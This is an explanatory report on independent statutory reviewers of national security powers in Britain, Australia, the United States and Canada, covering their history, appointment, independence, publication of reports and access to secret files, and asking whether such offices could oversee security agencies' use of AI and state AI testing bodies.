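# Independent statutory reviewers as a check on AI safety institutes and security agencies

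## What independent reviewers do and how the office arose

An independent reviewer is a person or small board from outside the government that examines national security powers or the agencies that use them. Reviewers hold their posts under statute, read secret material and report in public. Britain has the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation (IRTL), a post whose predecessors date back to the late 1970s. It also has the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which approves surveillance warrants and inspects how agencies use them. Australia has the Independent National Security Legislation Monitor (INSLM), the United States has the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), and Canada has the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA).

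All of these offices exist because outsiders cannot easily judge whether police and intelligence agencies need the unusual powers they hold, such as detaining a traveller at an airport without suspecting them of anything or freezing a person's bank account before any trial. The case for such powers rests largely on intelligence that the public cannot see, and most of the people who can see it work for the government that wants the powers. When a minister tells Parliament that a power has stopped attacks, the claim may well be true, but a newspaper, a charity or an ordinary member of Parliament has no way to check it.

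### Independence, access and publication

The clearest account of the office is *Independent Review of Terrorism Laws*, the paper behind a February 2014 lecture by David Anderson, a London barrister who was the UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation (IRTL) from 2011 to 2017. It describes independent review as three ordinary ideas that are radical in combination: the government picks someone for their independence, lets them see classified documents and question security staff without restriction, and promptly publishes their conclusions whether it likes them or not. At the time, Anderson knew of only two governments that invited review on those terms.

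An independent reviewer has every reason to be frank. A Home Office official who decides that a power is useless can say so privately, but must then go on working for the same minister. A reviewer is, in Anderson's words, "unconstrained by the disciplines or loyalties of office". He makes an exception for the reviewer who has "gone rogue or gone native", and much of the practical design of these offices is meant to prevent one or the other.

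Many academics and campaigners are also independent, and they publish faster than any reviewer, but they cannot see the secret material. Because the reviewer can, a minister cannot dismiss the reviewer's criticism by saying "If you had seen what I have seen". The same access gives the reviewer's approval more weight. In 2012 the British government was arguing that American agencies had grown nervous about sharing intelligence because English courts had assumed a power to disclose it. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights could not question the officials or read the papers, and it described itself as "wholly dependent in this respect on the Independent Reviewer" for any test of the claim. Anderson, the reviewer, questioned the agencies, and later officials in Washington, and told the committee that the nervousness was real.

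A reviewer's reports are published, unlike a confidential adviser's advice, which ministers can suppress. Section 36 of the *Terrorism Act 2006* requires the Home Secretary to lay each report before Parliament once satisfied that doing so will not prejudice criminal proceedings, and it gives no power to remove passages. Prompt publication also matters. Anderson's reports came out within three weeks of delivery, whereas the Australian government received the INSLM's second report in December 2012 and released it in May 2013, on the day of the federal budget. Australia's Attorney-General now has thirty calendar days or fifteen sitting days, whichever ends sooner, to release a report, according to INSLM's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

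The public sees the reviewer's conclusions but only part of the evidence for them. Lord Elton, the Home Office minister who described the role to the House of Lords in 1984, wanted "a person whose reputation would lend authority to his conclusions" because some of the underlying information would stay secret. Readers of a report must still trust someone, but that person is now a named outsider rather than a minister, which is an improvement only while the outsider deserves their trust.

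Independent review can also do harm by helping to close off other forms of scrutiny. Anderson's paper, subtitled "Searchlight or Veil?", gives an example of the veil. In 2011 a traveller asked the High Court for permission to challenge the power to stop people at ports. The judge refused, noting that the annual reports of Anderson's predecessor, Lord Carlile, had confirmed that the power was effective and necessary. Anderson later pressed for a public consultation on the same power. Because an outsider's approval can protect a government, the government has an interest in who that outsider is.

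### Other kinds of oversight

People often use "oversight" for several jobs, which differ in what the overseer examines and what happens when they object. Australia separates some of these jobs more clearly than most countries do.

The Independent National Security Legislation Monitor (INSLM) reviews laws. The INSLM asks whether a statute works, is still necessary and proportionate to the threat, properly protects individual rights and fits Australia's international obligations, and then recommends changes that Parliament is free to ignore. A separate officer, the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, examines whether agencies' operations were legal and proper under existing laws, and can take complaints. If an agency faithfully applies a bad law, the Inspector-General may therefore find nothing unlawful while the INSLM recommends repeal.

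The UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation (IRTL) resembles the INSLM in this respect. The reviewer tells members of the public that the office cannot investigate particular incidents or provide redress for them. Someone wrongly detained by police may give the reviewer useful material for a report, but must seek a remedy elsewhere.

In Britain, a minister who wants to authorise the most intrusive kinds of surveillance generally needs one of IPCO's Judicial Commissioners, who are current or former senior judges, to approve the warrant before it takes effect. A refusal stops the operation, which a report to Parliament cannot do. But a judge who reviews one application at a time is badly placed to consider whether the power should exist.

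Elected politicians carry out parliamentary oversight. Australia's Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security examines the agencies' spending and administration, and scrutinises national security bills. When a bill would grant new powers, the committee often recommends that the reviewer, the INSLM, examine how the law is operating, usually three years after it passes. The INSLM can then study actual cases, whereas the committee had only predictions when it judged the bill.

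Regulation means setting or enforcing binding rules and penalising those who break them. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, can fine an online platform up to 10% of its worldwide revenue for breaching its duties under the Online Safety Act 2023. An independent reviewer has no comparable power and must persuade someone else to act.

Real offices combine these jobs. IPCO both approves and inspects. Under Canada's *National Security and Intelligence Review Agency Act* (2019), NSIRA reviews what agencies do, investigates complaints about them and may make findings on whether a department's use of its powers was lawful, reasonable and necessary. PCLOB has the least tightly defined mandate, since Congress asked it to advise on proposed laws and policies and to review how existing ones work in practice.

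### How the British office grew

The office of the IRTL developed in stages. On 21 November 1974 bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people, and within eight days Parliament passed the first Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act. It banned the IRA, gave the police wide new powers of arrest and detention, and allowed ministers to exclude people from Great Britain or from Northern Ireland. Parliament had to renew these powers every six months at first, and every twelve months from 1976. In the renewal debate of March 1977 the Home Secretary, Merlyn Rees, spoke of a need to reassure people who did not support the IRA but worried about civil liberties.

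That December the government commissioned Lord Shackleton, a former Labour minister, to assess how the Acts were working. His terms of reference required him to accept "the continuing need for legislation against terrorism", so he could not question whether Britain needed such laws. He reported in August 1978. Ministers accepted several of his recommendations, including a seven-day limit on detention at ports and the publication of quarterly statistics, which every later reviewer has relied on. They rejected his proposal to let the offence of withholding information about terrorism lapse in Great Britain.

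Earl Jellicoe, a former Conservative minister, wrote the next review, in 1983, and complained that the renewal debates were brief and perfunctory. The government responded by having an outsider report before each debate. Researchers at the University of Birmingham note that Lord Elton offered annual review partly to head off an amendment that would have written a commission of inquiry into the 1984 Act. The arrangement had no statutory basis and rested on what Elton told the Lords, including his assurance that the reviewer would see sensitive security information and ministerial correspondence.

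Sir Cyril Phillips, Viscount Colville and the barrister John Rowe did the job between 1984 and the turn of the century. Colville recommended as early as 1987 that exclusion orders should lapse. Rowe defended them, even after an incoming Home Secretary had indicated that he was inclined to drop them. One critic called Rowe's approach blinkered, but a reviewer also shows independence by arguing for more power than a minister wants.

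The Terrorism Act 2000 made the temporary powers permanent and ended the annual renewal votes, so regular review became a more important check on the powers. Lord Carlile, a former Liberal Democrat MP, accepted the post of reviewer on 11 September 2001, a few hours before the attacks in the United States.

Parliament seems to have put the office of Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation into statute piece by piece between 2001 and 2006, usually alongside a controversial new power. Section 28 of the *Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001* obliged the Home Secretary to appoint someone to review the indefinite detention of foreign suspects. Carlile (2005), in *Anti-Terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 Part IV Section 28 Review 2004*, confirms that he had held this role since the Act became law. In 2005, Parliament also required a reviewer for control orders, which restricted the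 movements and contacts of unconvicted suspects. The history on the Independent Reviewer's website dates the office's statutory basis to this requirement, which is a little late. The main duty, to review the Terrorism Act 2000 itself, followed in 2006.

Since a reform in 2015, the reviewer has had to report every year only on the Terrorism Act 2000 and can choose which of the other terrorism laws in the remit to examine. Ministers also planned a Privacy and Civil Liberties Board around then but never set it up. No single Act yet sets out the IRTL's mandate, powers and duties.

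The latest addition is a reviewer for the state threats laws, which cover espionage, sabotage and foreign interference. Section 63 of the *National Security Act 2023* requires the post, and in February 2024 the government gave it to Jonathan Hall, who was already the IRTL. The terms are tighter than in 2006. After consulting the reviewer, the Home Secretary may remove material from a report on grounds that include national security, the country's economic well-being and the continued working of the bodies under review, and must then tell Parliament that material has been removed. Hall's term ended in November 2026, and *Welcome to the Independent Reviewer's website* names Rupert Jones as his successor in both posts. The Home Office's advertisements that summer put the terrorism job at about three days a week and the state threats job at about two, which together make a full working week for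 one person.

### The five offices compared

| Office | Founding law | One person or several | What it reviews | Can it compel anything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRTL (UK) | No single Act; chiefly *Terrorism Act 2006*, section 36 | One, part-time | How terrorism laws operate | No. Access rests on convention and trust |
| INSLM (Australia) | Independent National Security Legislation Monitor Act 2010 | One, full-time or part-time | How national security and counter-terrorism laws operate, and whether they remain necessary and proportionate | Yes. It can summon witnesses and demand documents, and refusal is a crime |
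| PCLOB (US) | Statutes of 2004 and 2007, now 42 USC 2000ee | Full-time chair and four other members | Federal policies and actions against terrorism, for their effect on privacy and civil liberties | Partly. Federal agencies must give it access; for outsiders it must ask the Attorney General to issue a subpoena |
| NSIRA (Canada) | National Security and Intelligence Review Agency Act 2019 | Chair and three to six other members | Any national security or intelligence activity in any federal department, plus complaints | Yes, from departments, except for Cabinet confidences |
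| IPCO (UK) | Investigatory Powers Act 2016 | A commissioner and up to 15 Judicial Commissioners | Public authorities' use of covert powers, including approval of warrants | Yes. Officials and telecommunications companies must supply what a commissioner requires |

The UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation (IRTL) has no legal power to compel anyone to produce information, whereas a witness who ignores a summons from Australia's Independent National Security Legislation Monitor (INSLM) risks six months in prison. Anderson defends the British approach on the grounds that successive reviewers have got what they needed, and that both sides know a reviewer could complain to Parliament or the press.

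The size of a reviewer's office depends on its task. According to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers* page, over 600 public authorities can use covert powers, too many for one barrister to inspect. But one person can review statutes, as Anderson did, producing nine reports and 63 recommendations in his first three years with a special adviser, a junior official and very little other support. He opposed replacing the post with a panel, partly because he feared its reports would be "the bland products of compromise".

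Boards can lose their quorum. PCLOB's governing statute, *42 USC 2000ee* (2024), sets a quorum of three and allows no more than three of the five members to come from one party. President Trump dismissed three members in January 2025, which left the board with too few members to take formal decisions. The statute also places PCLOB "within the executive branch" as an independent agency, so for this board "outside government" has to mean outside the departments it reviews. Its members may hold no other federal post while they serve.

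For new technology, the column on what each office reviews may matter most. The IRTL's remit is a list of statutes, and in 2014 Anderson pointed out that the Counter-Terrorism Act 2008 was still not on it. PCLOB's remit is limited to terrorism. NSIRA's remit covers intelligence activity anywhere in the federal government, so if a Canadian agency adopts a new tool for intelligence work, NSIRA can review it without waiting for Parliament to pass or amend a law.

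### The two questions about AI

Security agencies now use artificial intelligence, and some governments also test it. A state AI evaluation body is a government unit that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. In one of these tests, called a model evaluation, the testers might set a model to find flaws in software, or try to talk it out of refusing a dangerous request, and then record how successful the attempt was.

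The state's AI testers cannot always publish what they find, because a full account of how a model helped with a weapon could help somebody build one. The public must then rely on officials to describe results that outsiders cannot check. Could an independent reviewer check how security agencies use AI, and could such a reviewer also audit the testers?

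## Appointing the reviewer and keeping the office credible

Readers have to take much of an independent reviewer's report on trust, and in Britain the ministers under review make many of the decisions that affect this trust. They choose the reviewer, set the pay, decide whether to renew the term and control when each report appears.

### Who appoints

The Home Secretary appoints the UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, and used to do so informally. Anderson, who took the post in 2011, met three strangers who had told his clerks that the Home Office wanted legal advice. They told him instead that the Home Secretary, with whom he had no connection, wanted him as reviewer. They did not seem to mind that his clients included an alleged former associate of Osama bin Laden. Anderson calls the method "intriguing, if indefensible". It would not have stopped a minister from appointing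 a friend.

In 2013 the government reclassified the post as a public appointment, which requires an open competition. In the competition of summer 2026, the Home Office still did most of the choosing. Ministers pick the panel that interviews candidates. The Home Office's recruitment pack, *Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation* (2026), lists three panel members. The chair was the director general of the Homeland Security Group, the part of the department that handles counter-terrorism, and the second member was a deputy director from the same group. Only the third, the retired judge Sir Peter Gross, came from outside the department. The Home Office told applicants that ministers also have a say on the shortlist and can run the competition again if they do not want any of the candidates.

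The Home Office announced Rupert Jones's appointment on 16 November in *Reviewer of state threats and terrorism legislation appointed* (2026). Jones had been a judge of the Upper Tribunal and a member of the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about unlawful surveillance by the state. He took over both of Jonathan Hall's posts, reviewing terrorism and state threats legislation, on 23 November.

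Jones's background suggests that he can handle secret material and is used to hearing both sides, but it cannot show how he will behave when he disagrees with a Home Secretary. Two of the three members of the panel worked for the group whose powers the appointee would review. Nothing suggests that the panel wanted a pliable candidate, and its officials probably know the job better than most outsiders would. Still, anyone designing a similar office could improve on this arrangement quite easily, by giving outsiders a majority on the panel or by letting a parliamentary committee question the chosen candidate before the appointment takes effect.

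Ministers can also weaken the office by leaving it empty. Max Hill, Anderson's successor, left in October 2018 to become Director of Public Prosecutions. The University of Birmingham's *Job Vacancy*, a blog post from his last day, points out that the government had known since the summer that he was leaving but had not yet advertised the post. Security vetting would add months to the appointment. Parliament was meanwhile considering a bill that would make it an offence to view a single item of terrorist material online, a proposal Hill had criticised.

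The reviewer's post was vacant until Hall started in May 2019. During the vacancy, the Home Secretary, Sajid Javid, removed the citizenship of Shamima Begum, who had left London as a schoolgirl to join Islamic State. Lander (2019) reported in *New terror watchdog appointed after six-month vacancy* that critics worried nobody was overseeing the decision. The 2026 handover was much better because Jones started as Hall's term ended.

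### Length of term and outside work

The reviewer serves a three-year term. Under the Home Office's conditions, reappointment depends on a satisfactory annual appraisal and ministers' agreement. Anderson mentions a ten-year limit. Lord Carlile served for more than nine years and Anderson for six. The government announced a second three-year term for Hall in *Reappointment of Jonathan Hall QC as Independent Reviewer* (2022), and the Home Office's *Appointment extension of Jonathan Hall KC as independent reviewer* later added 18 months.

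A reviewer who wants a second term must therefore get it from the minister whose powers they have been criticising. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether this has ever softened a report, because they cannot see the criticism that a reviewer decided not to make. Anderson was renewed in 2014 after twice calling for a public consultation on port powers that the authorities valued highly, so criticism does not automatically rule out a second term.

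A single longer term would remove the problem. Britain already has one for the Commissioner for Public Appointments, who regulates competitions like the one Jones won. The Commissioner serves a five-year, non-renewable term, according to the Cabinet Office's *Appointment of the Commissioner for Public Appointments* (2026). But a poor appointment would last longer, and a good reviewer would have to leave just when they knew the subject best. A fixed term also protects a reviewer only if the government cannot dismiss them before it ends, as the American dismissals of January 2025 showed.

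Anderson and Hall both thought the reviewer should be part-time. Anderson argued that the chance to keep practising law had attracted strong candidates and was the "surest protection" against the pressures of the job. Hall, in the barristers' magazine Counsel, wrote that barristers learn humility and scepticism from arguing in court, and that independent practice reminds reviewers that they are outsiders. A barrister with other clients also doesn't depend on the Home Office's goodwill for an income.

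This protection has been shrinking. The terrorism post now pays £202,800 for about 156 days a year, and the Home Office advertised the state threats post at £130,000 for about 100 days. Together these come to £332,800 for a full working year. An earlier Home Office advertisement, also titled *Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation*, offered £800 a day for 150 days, or £120,000. Better pay may well attract more candidates, but someone who earns nearly all their income from these two posts has much more to lose if ministers decline to reappoint them. Hall had already found that the second post and three one-off reports in the first half of 2025 limited his work as a barrister. Giving the posts to two people would restore some of the protection, but it would also divide two closely related sets of laws between them.

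### Staff and workload

For most of his time in office, Anderson had very little help. He read secret papers in a secure room at the Home Office. Clive Walker, a law professor at the University of Leeds, sent him a reading list every fortnight and answered his questions. In his report on 2013, Anderson warned that he was working at the limit of his capacity.

In *Shades of Independent Review*, his account of his second term, Anderson writes that the government gave him an extra £50,000 after the 2015 election and that he chose how to spend it. He promoted Walker and took on two barristers, Alyson Kilpatrick and Hashi Mohamed, as part-time advisers. Their security clearance did not come through until 2016, so they contributed only to his last two reports.

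The reviewer's freedom to pick staff matters because an adviser on loan from a department may hope to go back there. When Anderson reviewed surveillance law in 2014 and 2015, his team included a retired security official and a human rights barrister but no serving civil servants. He thought the team's internal arguments had improved the report. Vetting narrows the choice of staff. For his 2016 review of bulk surveillance powers, Anderson could use only people who already had clearance, which favours those who have worked with the agencies before. An office that expects urgent work should probably get a pool of outsiders vetted in advance.

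Australia's experience shows how much a small office depends on one or two people. *The UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism*, by the legal scholar Jessie Blackbourn (2017), compares the British office with the INSLM, its Australian counterpart. When Roger Gyles held the Australian post, his only adviser left partway through an inquiry and the report was months late. By February 2016 he had the equivalent of four full-time staff.

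More staff will not help much if ministers fill the reviewer's time. The reviewer proposes a work programme each January, but ministers can ask for extra reports at any point. Anderson received five such requests in his second term. Some of those reports were very influential, but they delayed his planned reviews of several powers that ministers use against individuals. When he wrote his account, nobody had reported on two powers created in 2015, one to seize passports and the other to keep suspects out of the country temporarily. Ministers could cause such delays without any bad intention. A reviewer's statute could guard against them by reserving time for subjects the reviewer chooses, or by requiring ministers to pay for the extra work they commission.

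### One reviewer or a panel

The idea of replacing the single reviewer with a panel dates from 1984, when the government rejected it on security grounds, and Walker later revived it. Anderson accepted that a panel could bring more varied approaches and perhaps more authority, but he thought the losses would be greater. He feared that a panel would write bland reports, and he doubted that it could maintain the personal relationships with officials on which the job depends or attract candidates as strong. A reviewer may also have to take a clear position before a parliamentary committee or on the radio at very short notice.

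Walker's side nearly won in July 2014, when the coalition government announced that it would abolish the reviewer and create an Independent Privacy and Civil Liberties Board. The Liberal Democrats, the junior partner, were the plan's main supporters. By the time the Counter-Terrorism and Security Act 2015 passed, ministers had decided to keep the reviewer and put the board under the reviewer's direction. The Liberal Democrats then left office at the May 2015 election, and the Home Secretary, Theresa May, chose not to set up the board, offering the £50,000 for advisers instead. The section creating the board stayed on the statute book, but Anderson called it "a dead letter for now".

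Since Britain never tried the board, the evidence on this question is indirect. A single reviewer can be fast. Anderson wrote a classified report on restrictions for terrorism suspects in six days in September 2014. An outside commission on counter-terrorism law took three years to report. According to Middle East Eye, it consisted of Sir Declan Morgan, a former lord chief justice of Northern Ireland, and 14 commissioners. The comparison is unfair, since the commission covered a whole field of law and Anderson had one narrow question, but 15 people probably couldn't have answered even that question in six days.

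Panels seem better at persuading people who might distrust any one author. In 2015 a panel at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, reported on surveillance law shortly after Anderson did. The panel largely agreed with him, and its members ranged from former heads of intelligence agencies to a campaigning journalist. Anderson believed this breadth had given his own proposals more legitimacy. He also accepted that a panel might suit an occasional review of terrorism law from first principles.

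An office with a single reviewer depends heavily on one appointment. If ministers choose badly, no colleague can write a dissent, and if the reviewer leaves, the office is empty, as it was after Hill left. A panel reduces both risks, although a board that needs a quorum can't act if it loses too many members. For a small office that reviews laws, one reviewer with a budget and a free choice of advisers seems better, provided that the appointment process is more independent than the present British one. The case for a panel is stronger when the work needs more kinds of expertise than one person has.

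### Getting the report published

The Home Secretary, not the reviewer, publishes the annual report by laying it before Parliament. The Treasury has done the same for reports on freezing terrorists' assets. The Terrorism Act 2006 requires the Home Secretary to lay the report "as soon as" criminal proceedings allow, but it doesn't set a number of days.

Delays in publishing the reviewer's reports have grown. Anderson's reports usually appeared three to six weeks after he delivered them. Hall delivered one at the start of November 2022, and the government laid it before Parliament in early March 2023. He took some consolation that officials had time to get used to his recommendations and might react less defensively. Later reports took longer still. Hall normally hands over a draft in November and expects publication early the next year, but he notes with regret in *The Terrorism Acts in 2024*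 (Hall, 2026) that his report on 2022 appeared in November 2024 and his report on 2023 in July 2025. By the time the report on 2022 came out, its account of how police had used their powers was almost two years old.

The government's reply can take months more. The response to the July 2025 report came on 11 December, in the Home Secretary's statement *Terrorism Legislation* (Mahmood, 2025). Departments also don't always tell the reviewer when a report is coming out. On the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's *Reports* web page, Hall promised only to try to warn readers on Twitter.

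The 2006 Act gives ministers no power to cut the terrorism reports, but the Home Office checks each draft for security and factual accuracy. Officials can use that check to argue about wording, and readers will not know what changed. In 2014 Anderson recommended that ministers consider express rules on excluding sensitive information, but Parliament did not add them when it reformed the office in 2015. The newer state threats law lets ministers make cuts, provided that they tell Parliament when they do. An express power of this kind may protect independence better than having none, because a cut that Parliament knows about is easier to challenge than one that a reviewer accepts in private. A good rule would combine narrow grounds for cuts, a duty to announce them and a fixed deadline like Australia's.

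A report that is never published does the most damage to the reviewer. Anderson's six-day report of 2014 helped to settle a dispute within the coalition, but he could not persuade the Home Office to publish even an edited version. He regretted this partly for the public's sake and partly for his own, since a reviewer may need to show that the advice followed from evidence and was politically neutral. If critics cannot read the report, they can reasonably suspect that the reviewer gave one side what it wanted, and the reviewer cannot answer them. Timing can create the same suspicion. Anderson delivered his 2015 report on surveillance law the day before the general election, so that nobody could suggest he had tailored it to the winner.

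Reviewers have one outlet that ministers do not control. Hall began publishing short notes on bills on his own website while Parliament was still debating them. The notes cannot include secrets, but they come out in time to affect a vote.

### Judging a reviewer's independence

Lord Carlile, the reviewer from 2001 to 2011, is the obvious example for anyone who thinks the office makes government powers look better supervised than they are. He gave qualified support to the indefinite detention of foreign terrorism suspects whom Britain could not deport. In 2004 the House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled that this breached human rights. He also supported, with qualifications, Tony Blair's proposal to let police question terrorism suspects for up to 90 days before charging them, which Parliament defeated. After control orders replaced indefinite detention, the High Court cited his reports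 in many cases about them.

Carlile's defenders can point to other parts of his record. He said the police were overusing a power to stop and search people without suspicion, which they used over 250,000 times in the year to March 2009. He also recommended a two-year limit on control orders, even though he had read the secret files on the people under them and knew the danger some might pose once released. Anderson considered this limit the most significant change made when a milder system replaced the orders in 2011. Anderson had reasons to be generous to his predecessor, but Carlile's recommendations are on the record.

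Courts used Carlile's reports both for and against the government. The European Court of Human Rights drew on them extensively when it ruled against Britain over stop and search, and a year later the High Court relied on them to refuse the challenge to the port powers. Reports that only shielded the government would have been of little use to the Strasbourg judges. Not every defeat for a power that Carlile supported is evidence that he was captured, since an independent person can look at secret intelligence and sincerely conclude that a harsh measure is necessary. We can learn little from a reviewer's support for the government unless we know how hard the reviewer tested the case for it.

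Blackbourn compared the offices' legal powers, vacancies, staffing and reports, so her research relies less on whether a reviewer agreed with ministers. Australia had the better statute, but its government tried to abolish the office in 2014 and then left it vacant for long periods. The reports also got worse. Bret Walker, the first INSLM, wrote four rigorous annual reports. Gyles wrote two, of eleven and twenty-four pages, which described the threat and his activities without evaluating the laws, though he did produce detailed reports on subjects the Prime Minister referred to him. Under Britain's weaker statute, Anderson averaged about three major reports a year, which Blackbourn rated consistently high.

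By 2021, Blackbourn considered both mechanisms strong and their future fairly secure (*Mechanisms for Reviewing and Monitoring National Security Laws*). Comparisons like hers can show whether an office is able to work independently and whether it produces careful reports, but not whether the reviewer judged the secret evidence correctly, because the researcher has not seen it.

Hall faced a harder test over Palestine Action, a protest group that claimed responsibility for damaging jets at an air force base in June 2025. The government banned the group under terrorism law the next month, and Hall publicly defended the decision. The JC quoted him calling its members "serious saboteurs who have given up on parliamentary democracy". The High Court later found the ban unlawful. According to the International Bar Association's *Freedom of expression*, the judges accepted that a very small number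 of the group's actions were terrorism but thought their nature and scale did not justify a ban.

In his annual report, published in April 2026 while the government was appealing, Hall criticised the law. Terrorism can include "serious damage to property", and Hall pointed out that no court had settled what this means. Because the definition does not mention violence, he thought it might reach people who pour paint over an artwork. He also found it "troubling" that someone could commit an offence by holding a placard that merely opposed the ban, because people must be free to disagree with the Home Secretary. He listed several ways to narrow the definition, such as requiring a risk to life or a connection to national security.

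The Reuters story *UK watchdog says counterterrorism law could hit protests, free speech* (Tabahriti, 2026) presented the report as a warning that the government risked stretching terrorism law beyond its purpose. The report is milder than that. Hall called it "unthinkable" to remove property damage from the definition altogether, offered his list only in case Parliament wanted to revisit the subject, and recommended nothing on it. He left the ban for the following year's report because of the court cases. Morgan's commission had gone further in November 2025. According to The Independent's *Major review finds current definition of terrorism is too broad*, it recommended limiting the property damage test to acts that seriously endanger life, national security or public safety, or that involve arson, explosives or firearms.

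Hall's position is clearer in the *Note on New Clause* (2026), which he published as Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation a few weeks before the report. Peers had amended a bill to let ministers ban "extreme criminal protest groups" that fell short of terrorism. Hall objected to using such strong powers where national security was not at stake. But he also objected that the new clause would give opponents of terrorism bans another argument in court, and he wanted to protect the existing power to impose those bans.

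Hall therefore seems to have been willing to criticise the wording of terrorism laws when this was awkward for ministers, but he was less inclined to criticise their individual decisions. Since 2019 he had attended almost every meeting of the Home Office group that considers bans, and he wrote that its internal debate impressed him. That might mean that the decisions were good, or that years of attending the meetings had made him sympathetic to the people making them. His published work does not show which is true. It also does not show how he would have written with a renewal at stake, since he described the report as his second-to-last.

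The journalist Owen Jones (2026), in *The UK’s Terror Watchdog Wanted to Ban Palestine Demos*, questioned Hall's independence after a tenure that coincided with what the article calls a crackdown on protest. Such an accusation is evidence of distrust, which is a problem for any reviewer, but it is not evidence of bias. Hall had also publicly opposed extending terrorism law to deal with protests about Gaza in 2023.

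Hall recognised the danger of becoming "institutionalised". To guard against it, he took hostile questions from journalists and callers to radio phone-ins, because he believed that he did not understand something if he could not explain it. Any reviewer can easily do the same, though an interviewer who has not seen the secret files has limited ability to challenge the answers.

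## Getting access to secret material

An independent reviewer needs access to the files to challenge officials better than an interviewer could. Some reviewers have a legal right to those files. Others rely on agencies to cooperate out of custom and to avoid the embarrassment of refusing. A legal right is safer, but overseers in Canada and Britain who had one have still received material late, and in one British case MI5, the domestic security service, gave its overseer false information.

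### Custom and legal right

The UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation (IRTL) gets access to secret material by custom. The reviewer receives a high security clearance, asks for documents and relies on the Home Office, the police and the intelligence agencies to supply them. Ministers sometimes promise access in writing for a single inquiry. When they asked Anderson to review bulk surveillance powers in 2016, the terms of reference committed the government and the agencies to provide "all necessary information, access and assistance".

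Anderson defended the customary system, but in 2014 he recommended that ministers consider giving the reviewer statutory access to classified information and statutory powers to gather it, an idea he took from Australia's Act. His two positions are compatible. A reviewer whom officials trust may never need a legal power, but officials may not trust the next one, and a reviewer with no right to a document will find it hard to show that withholding it was improper. The 2015 reform left out his recommendation.

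Australia's INSLM has the powers that Anderson had in mind. The Attorney-General's Department explains in *Independent National Security Legislation Monitor (INSLM)* that the office-holder can hold hearings in public or private and can demand relevant material outside a hearing, whatever its classification.

Canada's NSIRA has the most carefully drafted right of access. Its Act, as published by Justice Canada, entitles it to timely access to any information that a federal department holds, "despite any other Act of Parliament". This includes legal advice, which matters because an agency's lawyers will often have written down what they thought it was allowed to do. Departments don't lose their legal privilege by showing such advice to NSIRA. Department staff must provide explanations as well as documents, and NSIRA decides what is relevant. The exception is Cabinet confidences, which are the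 records of ministers' collective deliberations. The sections on access set no penalty for a department that is slow to respond.

In the United States, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) has a right to see classified records and interview agency staff. If an agency unreasonably refuses, the board reports the refusal to the head of that agency, who must then make sure the board gets access. The statute sets out no further step if the head refuses. It also gives the board no right to information about covert action, meaning secret operations to influence events abroad. The Attorney General can decline the board's request to subpoena a private company, but must give written reasons.

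IPCO is in a stronger position than the IRTL because section 235 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 gives its commissioners a legal right to information. Officials and telecommunications companies must also help with inspections, including by giving access to their systems if necessary.

A new statute could reasonably copy Canada's definition of what the reviewer may see and Australia's criminal penalty for refusing. Without the clause on relevance, which is easy to overlook, an agency can withhold a document by deciding that it has nothing to do with the review.

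### From vetting to the files

Vetting comes first and can take months. Britain requires developed vetting for regular access to top secret material. When Anderson put together his team in 2016, this took about six months, or four if the government hurried. An adviser hired on the first day of a reviewer's three-year term could spend a sixth of it waiting for clearance. Australia requires its INSLM to be a citizen with a "checkable background", and the check covers the person's whole life.

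The reviewer also needs a place to read secret material. NSIRA has its own offices inside the headquarters of Canada's two main intelligence agencies, the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) and the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), which intercepts foreign communications. This arrangement is convenient, but it depends on reviewers being able to enter the buildings. During the pandemic, NSIRA could not consistently use its office at CSIS and so lost much of its direct access to the computer systems there, according to its *National Security and Intelligence Review Agency Annual Report 2021* (2022).

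Who controls the storage of secret material also matters. In a British case, lawyers at MI6, the foreign intelligence service, ordered the retrieval of secret papers from a special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer who represents someone shut out of secret hearings. Matrix Chambers' *Judgment on Government Legal Department removal of sensitive material from special advocate* reports that the judge did not find an improper purpose but had serious concerns about how officials had handled the retrieval. A reviewer whose notes are kept in an agency's safe runs a similar risk of having them removed.

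A review usually opens with a letter to the people in charge. In October 2025, NSIRA's chair began a review of how Canadian agencies use AI with such a letter, *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Deschamps, 2025). She addressed it to 13 ministers and copied in 22 senior officials, including the heads of CSIS and CSE. She told them to expect requests for documents, system access, written explanations, briefings and interviews, and possibly inspections of technical systems. She also cited NSIRA's legal right of access, so a junior official can hardly claim not to know whether the reviewer is entitled to a file.

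The requests themselves are harder to get right. If the reviewer asks only for named documents, the agency has no reason to mention others the reviewer has never heard of, but a request for everything on a subject may take a year to answer and produce a very large volume of material. Investigators working for IPCO in 2025 asked both for particular documents and for all relevant material between certain dates. NSIRA's *Expectations for Responsiveness in Reviews* adds some useful rules. Departments should hand over records unaltered, include documents when unsure of their relevance, ask for extra time in writing, and list on request the search terms they used and the repositories they searched. Before withholding something as a Cabinet confidence, a department should get written confirmation from the Privy Council Office, which serves the Cabinet, so that it can't make the claim on its own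 authority.

Interviews reveal things nobody wrote down and show the reviewer which documents to ask for next. For a review of how CSIS obtains warrants, NSIRA held dozens of confidential interviews with staff of CSIS and the Department of Justice, and heard about problems it would not otherwise have known about.

A reviewer has the best access when it can search the agency's systems directly. In 2021, NSIRA's access varied a good deal between departments. At CSIS it could search the repositories itself when its office was open, and for that reason it reported a high level of confidence in the information behind one review. It had no direct access to the federal police's systems. The defence department keeps its information in more than 180 separate repositories, so even a reviewer with a login might not know where to look. A senior official there signed a statement that each answer was complete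 and accurate, which gave NSIRA someone to hold responsible if an answer was wrong. NSIRA also got direct access to some of the department's systems for one review.

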